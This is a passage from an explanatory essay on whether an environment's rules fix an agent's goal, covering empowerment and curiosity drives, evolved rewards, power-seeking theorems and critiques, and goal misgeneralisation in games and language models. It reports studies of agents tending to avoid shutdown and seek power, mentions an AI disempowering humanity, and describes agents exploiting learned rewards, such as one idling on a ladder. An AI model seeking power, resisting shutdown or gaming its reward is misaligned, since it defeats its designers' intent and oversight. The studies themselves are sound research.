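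The results were weaker in Craftax-Classic, where the best agent reached 51% of the score of one trained on the task. Exploration still gave agents a large head start. Keller and colleagues took a world model built with a reward called Never Give Up, which is higher for situations that are new compared with both the agent's recent experience and its whole lifetime, and trained it on the game's own reward for 500,000 steps. The agent scored 15.8, against 5.9 for one trained from scratch. Training from scratch took about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score.

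All these agents still needed a task reward to perform a task. Even in tests that allowed no task-directed practice, a separate part of the system used the task's reward to learn, inside the world model, what to do. Keller and colleagues kept that part from influencing exploration, which makes the comparison fair. It also means the experiments show how to prepare for an objective that someone else still has to provide.

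Among the drives, curiosity did best overall, but the best method varied with the environment, the type of observation and the test. The family that includes empowerment and skill discovery did poorly when agents had to learn to move using image observations. Choosing a drive therefore requires some idea of what kind of task is coming, which a universal objective would make unnecessary.

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, give a reason to begin without a task even when one is available. An agent that learns from a single reward may discard features of the world that don't matter for that reward but are essential for another. An agent that learns to control its surroundings has a reason to keep those features. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that a measure of empowerment that ignores the agent's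 goal correlates strongly with success at tasks in text games, web browsing and tool use. Empowerment is therefore a promising measure of ability, but an agent that can do many things could want to do any of them.

### Survival as a source of objectives

A bolder reply is that agents have these drives because agents without them die out, so no agent has to choose them. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that empowerment may help individuals survive, and so speed up evolution, by guiding them long before they die or reproduce. Under their formula, a dead agent has zero empowerment if its actions have no effect, so an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid predators without a separate instruction to do so.

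The need to survive may also correct some of the drives' failures. Belikov warns that an empowered agent could fixate on a switch with many settings, since the switch is easy to control and always responds. Two empowered agents could satisfy the drive by exchanging arbitrary messages, as long as each replied predictably. He doubts that a better formula would solve this and looks for a solution in the environment. If every action uses energy, and the agent's movements become unreliable when its energy runs low, its actions then carry less information about what happens next. This lowers its empowerment, which gives it a reason to leave the switch and find food.

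This remedy changes the rules of the environment by limiting the agent's energy. Belikov proposes the limit because he wants richer behaviour than playing with a switch. Real environments limit energy, as he points out, so the proposal is less artificial for a robot than for a program in a simulated maze. Even then, survival alone doesn't identify a particular way of life. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), includes sugar for a bacterium and social status for a chimpanzee among its examples of things worth having.

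Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, worked out how evolution could turn survival into more specific rewards. Their method needs a set of environments and a fitness function, which assigns a single number to an agent's whole life. They give an agent a candidate reward function, let it learn in environments drawn from the set, and record its fitness. The best reward function produces the highest average fitness.

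In one experiment, the agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary from one environment to the next. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't raise its fitness directly, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, the agent drank so much that it didn't eat often enough.

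A second experiment produced something like play. The agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at once, but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps, half of the agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the agent spent that half opening empty boxes and was ready when the food appeared. An observer who saw only the first half might reasonably conclude that the agent opened boxes for the sake of opening them.

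These experiments are strong evidence that dynamics can shape an agent's rewards. Nobody programmed the search to treat thirst as bad or boxes as interesting. Both results followed from how the environments worked, but only once Singh and colleagues had defined fitness as not being hungry. If they had instead counted the steps on which the agent wasn't thirsty, water would have been the direct source of fitness and food would have been irrelevant, because a hungry agent can still drink.

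In nature, organisms that leave more descendants become more common without anyone writing a fitness function. This follows from the dynamics of reproduction with inherited differences. The survival reply is strongest here, because someone who knew those dynamics and the starting population could in principle predict what later organisms would try to do. That inference wouldn't need to derive an "ought" from an "is", the step Hume questioned, because it concerns only what the organisms do pursue.

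The inference requires an environment in which some agents last or multiply because of what they do. The corridor isn't one, since every episode ends after ten steps and nothing the agent does affects whether there is another. With AI systems, developers usually choose which programs to keep based on their own goals. An engineer who deletes every robot that fails to reach her preferred end of the corridor will be left with robots that go to that end, whether it is the left or the right.

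## Whether what helps with most objectives is itself an objective

Agents with different final goals often need the same things first. A driver going to the coast and a driver going to the mountains both need fuel. So even if an environment's rules don't determine an agent's final goal, someone who knows the rules may be able to work out some of the agent's instrumental goals.

### Moves that win under both conventions

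In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps. Charles Bouton published a complete theory of the game in 1901. To use it, a player writes the size of each heap as a sum of different powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and counts how often each power appears across the heaps. Under normal play, where whoever takes the last counter wins, a winning move leaves every power appearing an even number of times.

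Suppose the heaps are 3, 4 and 5. Since 3 = 2 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1, the 4 and the 1 each appear twice but the 2 appears only once. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 removes the unpaired 2 and leaves 1, 4 and 5. This is the only winning move under normal play, and also under misère play.

Normal and misère play require different moves only when a player can leave nothing but heaps of one. From then on, every turn removes a whole heap, so the number of heaps determines who takes the last counter. A player should leave an even number of heaps under normal play and an odd number under misère play. For example, if the opponent responds to 1, 4 and 5 by removing the heap of 5, heaps of 1 and 4 remain. The player should then take three counters under normal play, leaving two heaps of one, or all four under misère play, leaving one.

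A player who follows Bouton's rule always gets to make this choice. If exactly one heap is larger than one, some power of two appears only once, so she never leaves her opponent such a position, and her opponent eventually has to leave her one. To play perfectly, she therefore doesn't need to know the winning condition until a single decision near the end.

The single-pile game had no shared winning moves, so how much two objectives have in common depends on the rules. It also depends on which objectives we compare. A player who wanted the game to last as long as possible would take one counter instead of two from the heap of three.

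### Counting reward functions

Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual examples are survival and acquiring resources. The thesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because agents with different final goals can still pursue the same instrumental goals.

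Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version for Markov decision processes. A simplified position from the video game Pac-Man, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, shows the counting behind it. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign these values:

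| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | right |

Going right is best in four of the six assignments, because each assignment that gives the ghost the highest value has two counterparts that give it to a fruit. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's produces one, and swapping it with the apple's produces the other.

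The theorem extends this to larger environments. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, and the agent can reach each region only through that action. Suppose also that the states of the second region can be relabelled so that everything the agent could do there matches something it could do in the first. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states make only the first action optimal as make only the second optimal. A related result, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, compares only the states or cycles of states in which an agent could settle. In the full game of Pac-Man, immediate death leads to one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others.

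Turner and colleagues measure a state's "power" by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions and excluding the reward for the state it is already in. Unlike empowerment, this measure takes account of what the results are worth. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A room with two states has a power of 2/3 if the agent can stay in either, because it will choose the better one, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. If the agent can stay in only one of them and must leave the other at once, the room's power is 7/12 for an agent that looks far ahead.

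Keeping options open matters most when some moves are irreversible. In the original corridor an agent can always walk back, so neighbouring cells have nearly the same power. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their power differs by at most 0.01.

Now suppose that cell 1 is a pit the agent can't climb out of, that the agent can stay in any cell, and that the episode never ends. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward should enter the pit only if cell 1 has the highest of the five rewards. This is true in 24 of the 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the cells, and in the other 96 the agent has a reason to stay out.

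### Why opposite objectives can agree

This is consistent with the earlier result that every goal-blind policy averages zero over an objective and its opposite, because the same first move can be best under both. If the cherry is worth 10, the ghost 5 and the apple 0, an agent should go right for the cherry, and under the opposite objective it should go right for the apple. If the ghost is the best outcome under one objective, it is the worst under the opposite one, where the agent should go right. So in every such pair, going right is best under at least one objective.

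But going right does not by itself raise an agent's average score. An agent that goes right and always takes the cherry averages 5 points over the six assignments, the same as if it ran into the ghost. If it instead takes whichever fruit is worth more, it averages 8.3. The extra options therefore help only an agent that knows its objective by the time it chooses between them. A goal-blind policy cannot base that choice on the objective, so the two results are consistent.

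### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli show that the theorem doesn't require an agent to find the best policy, which real agents rarely do. It requires only what they call retargetability. In this example, that means that whenever an agent's settings lead it to the ghost, swapping some of those settings around leads it to a fruit instead.

Many ways of choosing have this property. An agent that always picks the *worst* outcome also ends up with a fruit in four of the six assignments. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always gets a fruit in two assignments and has an even chance of getting one in the other four, so it never favours the ghost. The settings needn't be values. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent that receives a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1.

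They also describe an agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings are. Swapping the settings doesn't change its behaviour, so the argument doesn't apply to it, even though it is in the same environment as the other agents. Predicting whether an agent will keep its options open therefore requires knowing something about the agent as well as the rules.

The tendency gets stronger as the number of alternatives grows. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first move in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, simplifying the player's options to five actions: down, left, right, jump and up. If the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many shuffled reward functions lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to choose down.

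Turner and Tadepalli argue that people will want to direct a useful general-purpose AI system to many tasks, which requires it to be retargetable. They speculate that better training methods will produce systems that are more retargetable and therefore more inclined to seek power. This speculation is a forecast about how people will train AI, and the mathematics doesn't establish it.

### Learning the rules before the reward

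Knowing the rules of an environment helps with almost any objective. Chi Jin, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues made this precise in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agent first explores an environment without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the data it has already collected.

During exploration, the agent treats each state in turn as a target and learns a policy that reaches it as often as possible. It then uses these policies to gather data on what each action does. The method can ignore states that the agent hardly ever reaches, because they can't add much to any policy's return. The agent can use the resulting estimate of the dynamics to plan for any number of reward functions.

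Not knowing the reward in advance moderately increases the number of episodes the method needs. That number grows with the square of the number of states, whereas with the best methods for a single known reward it grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this quadratic growth in general.

This explains why Keller and colleagues' agents could prepare for tasks they hadn't seen, although they still needed a reward before they could perform one.

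### What the count leaves out

Counting reward functions gives each shuffled version the same weight, but real designers don't choose rewards by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If engineers nearly always put the charger in the pit, most real robots in that corridor will jump in, even though 96 of the 120 assignments favour staying out.

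Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so other ways of assigning those values to its options matter only if the agent could easily have had them instead. His example is a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values favours robbery, so one of the two assignments favours a crime. If the person could also blackmail or murder her, 18 of the 24 assignments would favour a crime, but the person would be no more likely to commit one.

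The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where an agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Similarly, if the ghost in Pac-Man had ten different game-over screens, there would be twelve outcomes, and a game-over screen would be the best one in ten-twelfths of the assignments.

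A natural reply is that a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this but points out that it gives up the original argument, which used the number of states elsewhere to infer that agents avoid shutdown. This problem is more serious than unequal weights because it remains even if an observer weights all assignments equally. To count options sensibly, the observer needs to know which differences between states an agent is likely to care about, and the rules don't include that.

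Thorstad also separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that something would help with many goals, and that many agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Turner and colleagues could answer that a complete reward function already includes these concerns, so robbery isn't optimal under his. But that brings back the question of which complete reward functions agents are likely to have.

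Thorstad is fairly optimistic about the answer. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. Such a reply is weak evidence of what a model would do, but his criticism of the counting argument doesn't rely on it.

Chance can also change the result. Suppose Pac-Man has to cross a bridge to reach the fruit, the bridge collapses 60% of the time, and a fall is worth 0 under every objective. Before Pac-Man crosses, a fruit worth 10 has an expected value of only 4. Going left to the ghost is now better in four of the six assignments, including the two in which the ghost is worth 5, although Pac-Man has more options on the right. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can break the symmetry their theorem requires.

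According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also finds some bias towards preserving options in such choices. But this doesn't imply a bias towards maximising the chance that those options remain. Gallow adds that an AI system that disempowered humanity might close off options by leaving itself fewer agents to interact with. So even if an agent favours open options, an observer may not be able to tell which action that implies.

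### Treating a means as an end

A chess player protects her queen because it helps her win. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses chess as an example of a task in which a designer can easily separate means from ends, by giving a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. This is harder in most tasks, and designers may be tempted to reward useful steps as well as the result.

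*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses an example with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay", to show how bad the results of treating means as ends can be. The paper uses "terminal goal" to mean a final goal.

| State | True reward per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | "move" reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε; otherwise the agent remains |
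| Instrumental goal | −1 | "move" leads to the terminal goal; "stay" keeps the agent here |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | the agent returns to the common state |

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves spends 15 steps on average in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, the best possible average. The worst is −1, which an agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

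Now suppose the designer thinks that the instrumental goal deserves some credit and gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1. That is only a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. Whether this does any harm depends on how long the agent has to wait in the common state:

| Average reward per step | Wait of 15 steps (ε = 1/15) | Wait of 30 steps (ε = 1/30) |
|---|---|---|
| Always moving, mistaken reward | 1.24 | 0.66 |
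| Staying at the instrumental goal, mistaken reward | 1 | 1 |
| Always moving, true reward | 1.12 | 0.59 |
| Staying at the instrumental goal, true reward | −1 | −1 |

The agent still does what the designer wants with the shorter wait, but with the longer one it does better under the mistaken reward by staying at the instrumental goal forever. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward then gets the worst possible result under the true reward. The agent's behaviour changes when ε falls below 1/19.

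Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for a designer who mixes the true reward of each state with its value, meaning the reward an agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. However small the share of value, a large enough M and a small enough ε will trap the agent. With a wait of 15 steps, the value of the instrumental goal is about 16.8 points above that of the common state, which is close to the terminal goal's margin of about 18.9 points. A mixture of 87% reward and 13% value is then enough to trap the agent. If the terminal goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait is 100 steps, just over 2% value is enough.

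People can produce this mixture without meaning to. In a common method of reward learning, they compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program infers a reward function from their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. If they also prefer clips that end in a promising position, the program counts that promise as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that the program learns the value function instead of the reward function if people judge by value in this way, each clip shows a single step, and the comparisons are unlimited and link all the states. In the example with a 15-step wait, using the value function as the reward traps the agent whenever M is more than about 1.08.

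In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from people. The player has to use a ladder to get the key needed to complete the level, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game, while the agent kept receiving the learned reward for being on the ladder.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can return to the means easily and to the end rarely or never, but they leave a general proof to future work. Rewarding a means isn't always harmful. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can add a bonus for reaching a promising state without changing the best policy, provided that the agent loses the bonus when it leaves. The agent then gains nothing more by waiting there.

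A means that serves most objectives can also be mistaken for a final goal. A designer can make keeping options open an agent's final goal by rewarding the agent for it. But if Pac-Man's final goal were to keep both fruits within reach, he would never eat either. Keeping his options open is useful to him because he will eventually give some of them up.

### What an observer can predict

Suppose an observer knows the rules of the corridor with the pit but not what the agent in it wants. If the agent is competent and cares about the long run, and each of the five cells is equally likely to be its favourite, there is an 80% chance that it will stay out of the pit. The rules don't supply these assumptions, but the observer needs to know much less to make them than to identify the agent's objective. The prediction is also fairly robust, since the chance would still be 67% if the pit were twice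 as likely as any other cell to be the favourite.

However, the observer can't predict where the agent will go instead. Watching it avoid the pit doesn't help much, because an agent that favoured any of the other four cells would do the same, so the probability of each rises only from 20% to 25%. Similarly, a Nim player who takes two counters from the heap of 3 probably plays well, but she would make the same move whether she wanted to take the last counter or to avoid it.

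## What experiments with identical rules and different goals show

An experimenter can tell which of two goals a player has only in a situation where the goals require different moves. The Nim player's opening doesn't reveal the player's goal because it is the right move under both winning conditions. Paired environments are better for this purpose because they differ only in the objective.

### How to build a valid pair

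Suppose an experiment tests a program on Connect Four and on a reversed version in which four in a row loses. Both versions must show the program the same board, allow the same legal moves, and drop each disc in the same place. They must also end at the same positions. If the reversed game continued until the board was full, the rules would differ as well as the goal, and either difference could explain the results. A task with no natural end must run for the same number of steps in both versions.

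The program should learn the goal only through the channel the experimenter chose, such as an instruction or a reward. A score on the screen or a victory tune would reveal the goal outside that channel.

Any opponent must play the same way in both versions. This is easy to get wrong because a program that searches ahead chooses its moves according to who wins the games it simulates, so changing the winning condition in the software also changes the opponent's goal. The experimenter has to keep the opponent playing for the original goal, even though it will then play the reversed game badly.

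The player should also move first equally often in both versions. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had language models switch sides halfway through each set of games for a similar reason. Models also sometimes fail to give a legal move. In that study, each model played 100 games of tic-tac-toe, and GPT-5 nano failed twice and GPT-OSS 120B eight times. If such a failure counts as a loss in both versions, the results no longer mirror each other. The experimenter can instead substitute a random legal move, which favours neither goal.

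### The sum test

The sum-to-zero result means that a goal-blind policy's win rates in the two versions of a valid pair must add up to 100%, counting each draw as half a win.

Suppose a program wins 90% of its games in the standard version and 10% in the reversed one. The two win rates add up to 100%, as they would for a program that ignored the goal. The results are therefore no evidence that the program used the goal, though they could be mistaken for those of a strong player that finds the reversed game difficult.

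The same reasoning applies to a weak player. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each play ten games of Connect Four against a search program, and all three models lost every game. If they had made the same moves against the same opponent in reversed Connect Four, they would have won every game without any understanding of the new goal.

Now suppose the program wins 90% of its standard games and 30% of its reversed games, with 200 games of each. The total is 120%, which is 20 points too high for a goal-blind policy. The standard error of the total, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

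√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.3 × 0.7/200) = √0.0015 ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9 percentage points. The excess is about five times that, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million such experiments. The program therefore used the goal, even though it still lost 70% of the reversed games. With only ten games of each version, the standard error would be 17 points and the same win rates would prove little.

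This calculation assumes that the games are independent. If neither player ever varies its moves, all 200 games may be identical, and the experimenter learns no more from them than from a single game.

A total of 100% doesn't prove that a player ignored the goal. The player may have understood the goal and changed its plan, but played too badly for the change to affect the results. A total well below 100% is evidence that the player responded to the goal in the wrong way, perhaps because it confused the two versions.

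The experimenter can also use the sum test to check the pair of versions by running both without telling the player the goal. If the total clearly differs from 100%, the player is getting information about the goal or the versions differ in some other way.

### Learning the goal from rewards

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes two tasks for a simulated two-dimensional cheetah. One rewards the cheetah for its forward speed and the other for its backward speed. The body, physics and episode length (200 steps) are the same in both.

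Their method trains a single policy on both tasks so that a little reward data is enough to adapt it to either. They compared it with a method that keeps the policy fixed and adjusts only a context vector, a few extra numbers in the policy's input. Each update used 20 new episodes.

| Average return | Before reward data | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues' method | −50.69 | 293.19 | 313.48 | 315.65 |
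| Context vector | −40.49 | −44.08 | −38.27 | −42.50 |

Before the first update, neither policy has any information about which direction earns reward. If the reward were speed alone and both directions came up equally often, such a policy would average zero. The averages are somewhat lower, perhaps because the simulation also penalizes effort, as many do. After one update, the return of Finn and colleagues' policy rises by about 344 points. Since the physics hasn't changed, the improvement must come from the reward data.

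The context vector also received reward data, but the return hardly changed. The same technique had worked well on an easier problem, moving a point to a target on a flat surface, so Finn and colleagues suspect it is too inflexible for the cheetah. An experimenter who tried only the context vector might have wrongly concluded that the rewards did not reveal the direction.

The benchmark became standard, but not every benchmark in its family consists of paired environments. *MAME* (2019) separates tasks that vary the reward, such as running forwards or backwards, from those that vary the dynamics. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) calls the cheetah tasks simplistic, partly because they have only two directions, and reports that a standard network did about as well on them as a more elaborate one. With two possible goals, a learner needs only one bit of information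 to know which one applies. Success on this benchmark is therefore good evidence that a system can use reward data, but weak evidence that it could identify one goal among thousands.

Takahashi, Fukai and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations*, changed the goal during learning, whereas each task in the cheetah experiment kept the same goal throughout. Their simulated environment has four underlying states, two of which give a reward with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1. Every 5,000 trials the probabilities swap, while the effects of the two actions stay the same. A policy that averaged 0.8 rewards per trial before the swap would average 0.2 afterwards if it didn't change. The best policy after the swap takes the opposite action in all four states.

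The researchers compared two learning programs, which had to discover the changes from their rewards. Irrelevant details turned the four states into 64 observations. One program tried to predict everything it observed, while the other grouped observations by what mattered for reward. Both adjusted to the new reward rule, but the one that grouped observations learned faster.

Takahashi and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which the reward rule stayed the same and the effects of the actions changed every 5,000 trials. Only the program that grouped observations kept up with the changes. The best policy after this change is the same as the best policy after the reward swap, so someone who saw only which action a successful agent took in each state could not tell whether its goal or its environment had changed. To attribute a change in behaviour to the goal, an experimenter therefore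 has to hold the effects of the actions fixed.

In one version of the environment, the irrelevant details depended partly on the latest reward, like a score on the screen. This did no harm here because the programs received the rewards anyway, but it would invalidate a test in which the player was not supposed to know its goal.

### Two goals that agree throughout training

Even unlimited reward data can't distinguish two goals that always earn the same rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) studies which goal an agent learns when the data fits more than one. In its version of the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right, so the rewards fit both "get the coin" and "reach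 the right-hand end".

The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible to the agent. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that its standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, 59% might suggest that the agent was seeking the coin. The follow-up suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

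Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games:

- An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway.
- An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected every key before it opened the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

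The key collector treated a means as an end, like the agents in Marklund and colleagues' example. The yellow gem case is different because neither choice is clearly a mistake. The training rewards fitted colour and shape equally well, so the agent's preference for colour must have come from the way it learned.

These experiments narrow down an agent's goal without fully identifying it. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level instead of moving right. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests that favoured "move right", but other goals remain possible. They also found that the part of the program that chose actions had learned a different goal from the part that estimated future reward, so saying the agent had one goal may be a simplification.

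Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation has the same problem. It compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour, one in which the agent is pursuing some reward function and one in which it is following a fixed program with no goal. To make the comparison, an observer has to decide beforehand how likely each reward function and each program is.

Both the original study and a later replication found that more varied training helps. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with a coin anywhere in the level. A little variety was not enough in the maze, where the agent continued to favour the corner until the region where the cheese could appear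 was quite large.

The 2023 follow-up also describes an agent that correctly pursued the moved coin after further training on the new levels without any reward information. The agent could learn from those levels that the coin was not always at the right-hand end, but not which of the two the designer wanted it to reach. Something in the learning method must therefore have favoured the coin, and a designer who wanted the agent to reach the end would have needed a different method.

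### Language models and reversed games

Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model can take a written statement of its goal as input. Its training data also includes much text about ordinary games in which four in a row wins. A game with the goal reversed, so that four in a row loses, shows whether the model follows the stated goal or the usual one.

Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, tested this by showing 14 vision-language models images of finished games of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes, and asking them to name the winner or the loser. The prompt stated either the usual winning condition or its reverse. There were no draws and only two possible answers, so a model that ignored the stated condition would be right under exactly one of the two conditions. The sum test therefore applies to these answers as it does to wins.

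| Model | Usual rule (% correct) | Reversed rule (% correct) | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 76.4 | 164.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.2 | 63.2 | 145.4 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.8 | 71.7 | 138.5 | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53.7 | 48.7 | 102.4 | 5.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 63.3 | 34.1 | 97.4 | 29.2 |
| Average of all 14 | 67.1 | 52.5 | 119.6 | 14.6 |

The average total is well above 100%, so the models made some use of the stated rule. The gap between the two scores shows how strongly the usual rule influenced their answers, and 13 of the 14 models scored higher under that rule. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Molmo2-4B both have totals near 100%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was close to guessing under either rule, while Molmo2-4B often identified who would normally have won and gave that answer regardless of the rule in the prompt.

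These scores give rough proportions if we assume that each answer follows the stated rule, follows the usual rule, or is a guess with an even chance of being right. The share that follows the stated rule is then the total minus 100%, and the share that follows the usual rule is the gap. On average, about 20% of answers followed the stated rule, 15% followed the usual rule and 65% were guesses. For GPT-5.2, the figures are 64%, 12% and 24%. These figures are approximate because a model that misreads a board isn't really guessing at random.

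The boards were identical under both rules, so difficulty reading the images doesn't explain the gap. The gap also remained when Alam replaced the pictures with text, with average scores of 69.2% and 58.6%. The wording did make a difference. Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless labels KAP and POM, and in some of these prompts explained that KAP was the favourable outcome.

| Wording | Direct answer: usual / reversed | Step-by-step reasoning: usual / reversed |
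|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1 / 52.5 | 85.0 / 74.1 |
| Meaningless labels | 65.4 / 63.1 | 84.8 / 84.1 |
| Labels explained as favourable and unfavourable | 66.2 / 53.5 | 85.5 / 77.3 |

With meaningless labels the gap almost disappeared, so the models could apply the reversed condition when it was only a definition. The gap returned once the models were told which label was the good one. This suggests that the models have expectations about which result a player should want, and that these interfere with following the instruction. Step-by-step reasoning made the models much more accurate, but a gap of about 11 points remained under the ordinary wording.

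When Alam further trained two small Qwen models on only the usual rule or only the reversed rule, their accuracy improved on that rule but fell below its original level on the opposite one. Training on both rules in two of the games improved their answers in the other two. As in CoinRun, training on examples that always point to the same goal can make a system default to that goal.

Alam left the games' names out of his prompts, but the models could probably still recognize the games. Rada and Lisý gave models disguised versions of tic-tac-toe with the same underlying moves and goal. The mildest version replaced X and O with B and W and omitted the game's name. The name still appeared in 83% of the summaries of GPT-5 nano's reasoning and in almost all of those of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's.

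In a harder disguise, players took turns claiming numbers, and the first to hold three that added up to 30 won. The numbers can be arranged on a tic-tac-toe grid so that every winning line has that total. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries, but 99% of its moves were optimal, compared with 96% in the ordinary game. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88% to 79%. The disguises had little effect on most models' play. An experimenter could reverse the goal of a disguised game to test whether models that don't recognise the game are less likely to pursue its usual goal.

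A model that correctly names the winner of a finished reversed game might still make the usual moves when playing one, rather than moves that suit the reversed goal. Testing this would require a full series of games against a fixed opponent.

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked them to work out legal moves and the resulting positions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a completely correct next position about 96% of the time. The study measured only how accurately the models simulated the games, so it doesn't show how well they would have played or whether they would have pursued a stated goal.

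### Clues outside the laboratory

Experimenters build matched pairs by removing clues to the environment's purpose, so the pairs can't show how often ordinary environments contain such clues. Once a pair is valid, a goal-blind total of 100% follows from arithmetic, so it isn't experimental proof that rules leave the objective open.

Measuring natural clues would take a different kind of experiment. A researcher could choose 100 published board games at random, remove every statement of who wins, and ask people to infer what was removed. Correct answers for 85 of the games would be good evidence that people can usually infer a board game's aim from its other rules. But the result would partly reflect what they already knew about board games, and it would be little evidence of how well they could infer the purpose of 100 warehouses.

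## What must be added to the rules to fix an AI system's objective

An engineer who wants a robot to wait at the left end of a corridor has to add information that the corridor's rules don't contain. She could let the robot watch someone who already goes there, put it in a building that people have arranged to suit themselves, write a reward function, or give it an instruction in words. Each method excludes some objectives but not others, and how many it excludes depends on what the robot can safely assume about the person who supplied the information.

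### Watching what an agent does

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour as well as the rules, which excludes some reward functions. If a competent agent in the corridor always goes left, it isn't pursuing a reward for cell 5 alone. But it might get one point per step in cell 1 and half a point in cell 5, since it would still go left for the larger reward.

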